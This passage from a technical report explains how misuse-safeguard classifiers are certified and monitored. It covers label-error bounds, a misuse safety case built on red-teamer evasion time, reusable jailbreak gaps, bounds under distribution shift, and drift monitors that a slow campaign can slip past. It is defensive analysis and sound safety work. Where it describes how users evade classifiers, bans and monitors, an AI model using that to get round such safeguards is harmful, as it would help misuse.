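3. The cut-off is the lowest uncertainty score at which this bound exceeds the permitted label error ε.
4. Experts label every text at or above the cut-off, and the others keep their machine labels.

With probability at least 1 − α, the share of final labels that are wrong is at most ε. The bound at each level can use the full α, as when a team tests a list of filter thresholds in order, because the method fails only if the bound is too low at the first level where the true share of wrong labels exceeds ε.

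The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are useless, but the number of texts experts have to check depends on how well the scores pick out mistakes. Suppose the judge mislabels 1,000 of 50,000 texts and the target is 500 mistakes, or 1%. Leaving sampling error aside, experts would need to check only 500 texts if the scores ranked all the mistakes highest, but 25,000 if the scores were random. The number of unnecessary checks is especially high when wrong labels in one group of texts get low uncertainty scores and correct labels in another get high ones, so Candès and colleagues suggest recalibrating the scores within groups.

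When several judges are available, a trained router can send each text to the judge that most reduces the number of expert labels needed, which is not always the most accurate judge. A judge that is always right but always reports low confidence saves no expert labels, because all its texts still go to the experts.

The method treats the dataset as fixed, so it needs no assumption about how the texts arose. Candès and colleagues allow the bound in the second step to be based on the normal approximation, but when mistakes are rare, a tester should use one of the finite-sample bounds they also describe.

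A dataset with at most 1% wrong labels adds one percentage point to the bound on a classifier's overall error. In a dataset of 50,000 messages, that limit allows 500 wrong labels, which could still include the label of every self-harm message. The errors most likely to remain are those where the judge was confident but wrong. A label counts as wrong here if it differs from the expert's, but experts can disagree on far more than 1% of cases. The two annotators of *Guarding with Judgment* differed on 14.5%, so a second expert could reject many of the labels covered by a guarantee based on the first expert's labels.

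## A safety case for misuse safeguards: when users adapt to the classifier

Even with correct labels, a random sample represents only the traffic it came from. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon can rewrite a blocked request until a version gets through, so the most dangerous requests may be unlike anything in the sample. A developer arguing that its product is safe has to take such users into account.

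Engineers call such an argument a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment (quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). Several of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

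The main claim is that the AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a fixed threshold. The people of concern are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. Classifiers check every request and reply. The developer also trains the model to refuse, verifies identities, bans accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks, and patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours.

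### From evasion time to risk

Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of an attempt to cause harm. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each person gets answered and how many hours that takes. Red-teamers keep their accounts during the test, but every ban they would have received adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

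An "uplift model" turns these times into risk. Let p_pre(t) be the chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds with an assistant that has no safeguards. A novice makes Q requests a day, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) extra days. With safeguards, the novice therefore needs r/Q + E(r) days to get as far as r/Q days would have taken without them:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

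The expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage per success and f(t) the distribution of how long people persist. The uplift is R with the guarded assistant minus R with no assistant at all.

Suppose 20 people a year each spend 100 days on an attempt. Each has a 0.1% chance of success with no assistant and a 2% chance with an unguarded one. If evading the safeguards takes 40 of those days, they get only as far as they would in 60 days with the unguarded assistant, which might mean a 0.5% chance each. The expected number of successes per year is then 0.02 with no assistant, 0.4 with the unguarded one and 0.1 with the guarded one. The safeguards cut the uplift from 0.38 successes a year to 0.08.

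The classifier's miss rate affects the result of these formulas only through E(r), which the developer measures directly with red-teamers. The argument still depends on sampling, because the requests must represent what novices would ask and the red-teamers must be at least as skilled as the novices. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement to support the claim that the requests are representative, so that claim has no confidence level.

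The developer keeps red-teaming after release, when many more people are looking for gaps and may share what they find. If risk is forecast to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless, and in that simulation risk took three months to cross the threshold.

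That result depends on illustrative parameters and assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts, which seems optimistic if it circulates publicly. The month starts only when the developer notices the problem, so if a jailbreak spreads privately for two months first, the safety margin in the simulation is gone. For harms that take only days or a few requests, a month is too long, and Clymer and colleagues don't resolve those cases.

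### A 1% miss rate and a user who keeps trying

If a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests and a user makes 100 independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

The certificate for the 1% rate can be perfectly correct and still be little comfort to a developer who wants to stop this user.

The situation is worse if the user can reuse a success. Two classifiers can both have a miss rate of 1%, but one misses any wording of a request 1% of the time, at random, while the other always misses the same 1% of wordings and always catches the rest. A test that uses each text once cannot distinguish them. With either classifier, a user who tries random new wordings needs 100 tries on average for the first success, or about eight hours at five minutes per try.

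Now suppose the user needs 200 answers. Against the first classifier, each answer takes another eight hours, for a total of about 1,700 hours. Against the second, the wording that gets the first answer also works for the other 199 requests, so those answers take almost no extra time. The total evasion times differ by a factor of nearly 200, although the two classifiers have the same miss rate.

A reusable gap may also be too rare to show up in a sample. If one harmful text in 100,000 has a style that the classifier never catches, a random sample of 3,000 harmful texts has only a 3% chance of containing one. But someone who knows about the style can use it every time, and the classifier will miss all of their harmful texts.

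Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied how such risks grow with the number of queries. They estimated the probability p_i that query i produces a harmful output, so the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − Π(1 − p_i). Because much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest p_i, they fitted a curve to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This method helps extrapolate from a small test to a deployment, but it assumes that later queries come from the same source and that users don't adapt.

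Experience supports measuring the effort needed to find a jailbreak as well as error rates. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a yes-or-no test for them would have failed every system. However, experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier.

### What average rates are still good for

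Most users do not try to evade the classifier, so a false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic is a good guide to how often a filter will wrongly block them. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless conversations produce about 10,000 wrong blocks. Average miss rates also matter for large-scale monitoring. If a classifier misses each harmful message independently with a probability of 30%, the chance that it misses all ten harmful messages from one account is about six in a million. The chance is much higher if the messages share a template.

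The average miss rate affects even users who search for gaps, because their failed attempts leave a record. At a 1% miss rate, a searcher fails 99 times on average before the first success. If the developer bans an account after ten flags, the searcher loses about ten accounts, and replacing them at five hours each adds about 50 hours to the eight spent writing requests. At a 10% miss rate, the searcher would have a 65% chance of succeeding before the first ban. A lower miss rate therefore increases E(r), but this protection disappears if the user gets a working method from someone else.

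### Bounds for a population that has shifted

Traffic changes even when nobody is targeting a particular classifier. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023 for *JailbreaksOverTime*. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, so a certificate from the first month that the miss rate was below 1% would have become false.

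Retraining the detector weekly on its own labels reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. The detector could label an entirely new type of jailbreak as harmless and then train on that label. The study also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector.

A bound can allow for change if the tester limits in advance how far the population may move. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance ρ, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the original error rate is e, their bound for simple errors becomes

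new error ≤ e + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√((2 − ρ²)e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e).

The table applies it to a classifier with a certified error rate of 1%. The middle column shows how much of the new traffic would have to be entirely unlike the old to produce each distance.

| Hellinger distance | Share of entirely new texts | Upper limit on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 5.7% |
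| 0.2 | 8% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 25% |

If 2% of the traffic were new and the classifier got all of it wrong, the error rate would be about 3%. The limit of 5.7% is higher because it also allows for traffic shifting towards the old texts that the classifier gets wrong, which is where an adaptive user would move.

The bound works for any classifier, but the tester has to assume a value for ρ because the original sample contains no information about the future. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out a related limit for trained classifiers: the original data cannot show how far the correct labels have shifted for new inputs outside the range of the old ones. If a user sends only texts of a kind absent from the sample, ρ is 1 and the only valid bound is 100%.

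### Watching a deployed classifier

Instead of assuming a limit on change, a developer can keep labelling samples of live traffic and look for an increase in errors. Repeating an ordinary test every week doesn't work, because 52 independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with a confidence sequence. Their test raises an alarm when

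lower bound on live error > upper bound on original error + tolerance.

The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. This guarantee holds however the traffic drifts, as long as the labelled examples are independent.

The test reacts slowly when the traffic drifts because it tracks the average error since monitoring began. Suppose the error rate is 1% for the first 10,000 labelled messages and then jumps to 5%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the average crosses the limit only after another 3,333 labelled messages, and the alarm comes even later. Starting new tests at regular intervals reduces the delay but allows more false alarms.

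Machine labels can slightly shorten the delay before an alarm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combined one true label with 15 machine-labelled examples at each step. In a test on a question-answering model, the average error crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when they used true labels alone.

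For harm classifiers, which error rate the developer monitors matters more than the method. When harm is rare, a classifier's overall error rate would barely rise even if it suddenly missed every harmful case, so the developer has to monitor the miss rate, which takes far more labels.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a monitor that does not need live labels. Small probes, trained on a safety classifier's internal activations, estimate whether each decision is wrong. A cumulative-sum test then adds up evidence that low-confidence decisions have become more common than in normal traffic. In 100 simulated campaigns, each from a harm category that the probes had not seen in training, campaign texts rose gradually from zero to 30% of traffic. The monitor detected every campaign, at a median share of 11.5%. By then about 420 campaign texts would have arrived,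 so a careful individual with a few dozen requests could easily go unnoticed.

The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 clean runs, or 15.6%, within its allowance of 30%. That allowance comes from calibration on clean traffic, so it is weaker than Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee. When Sandoval and Topcu ran several campaigns in a row, they added each repaired campaign to the monitor's baseline of normal traffic. The monitor then raised no alarm for two later campaigns, one of them fraud.

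### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

A developer that expects users to search for gaps can also block some requests that are probably benign. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". Anthropic builds one into its cybersecurity classifiers, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the company made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, accepting more false positives in return for fewer misses.

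This can make sense when a miss is much worse than a wrong block. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to block every request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests blocked near that threshold would be harmless.

The margin also limits what a successful evasion achieves. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign, and the margin covers much of the third category and some of the fourth. A jailbreak that gets just past the classifier may reach only low-risk material. Anthropic says the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this kind. One of them, found by Amazon researchers, led the US government to restrict the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more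 harmless coding and debugging requests. The 99% figure covers only that technique and does not bound the miss rate for others.

The biology classifier that Anthropic retrained in August had started with an even wider margin because, according to Anthropic, the alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months. A classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests can have a narrower margin without missing more harmful ones.

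Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks also reflects the difference between an average miss rate and a reusable gap. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many different tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can find it. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, and one that is already public gets the full score for discoverability.
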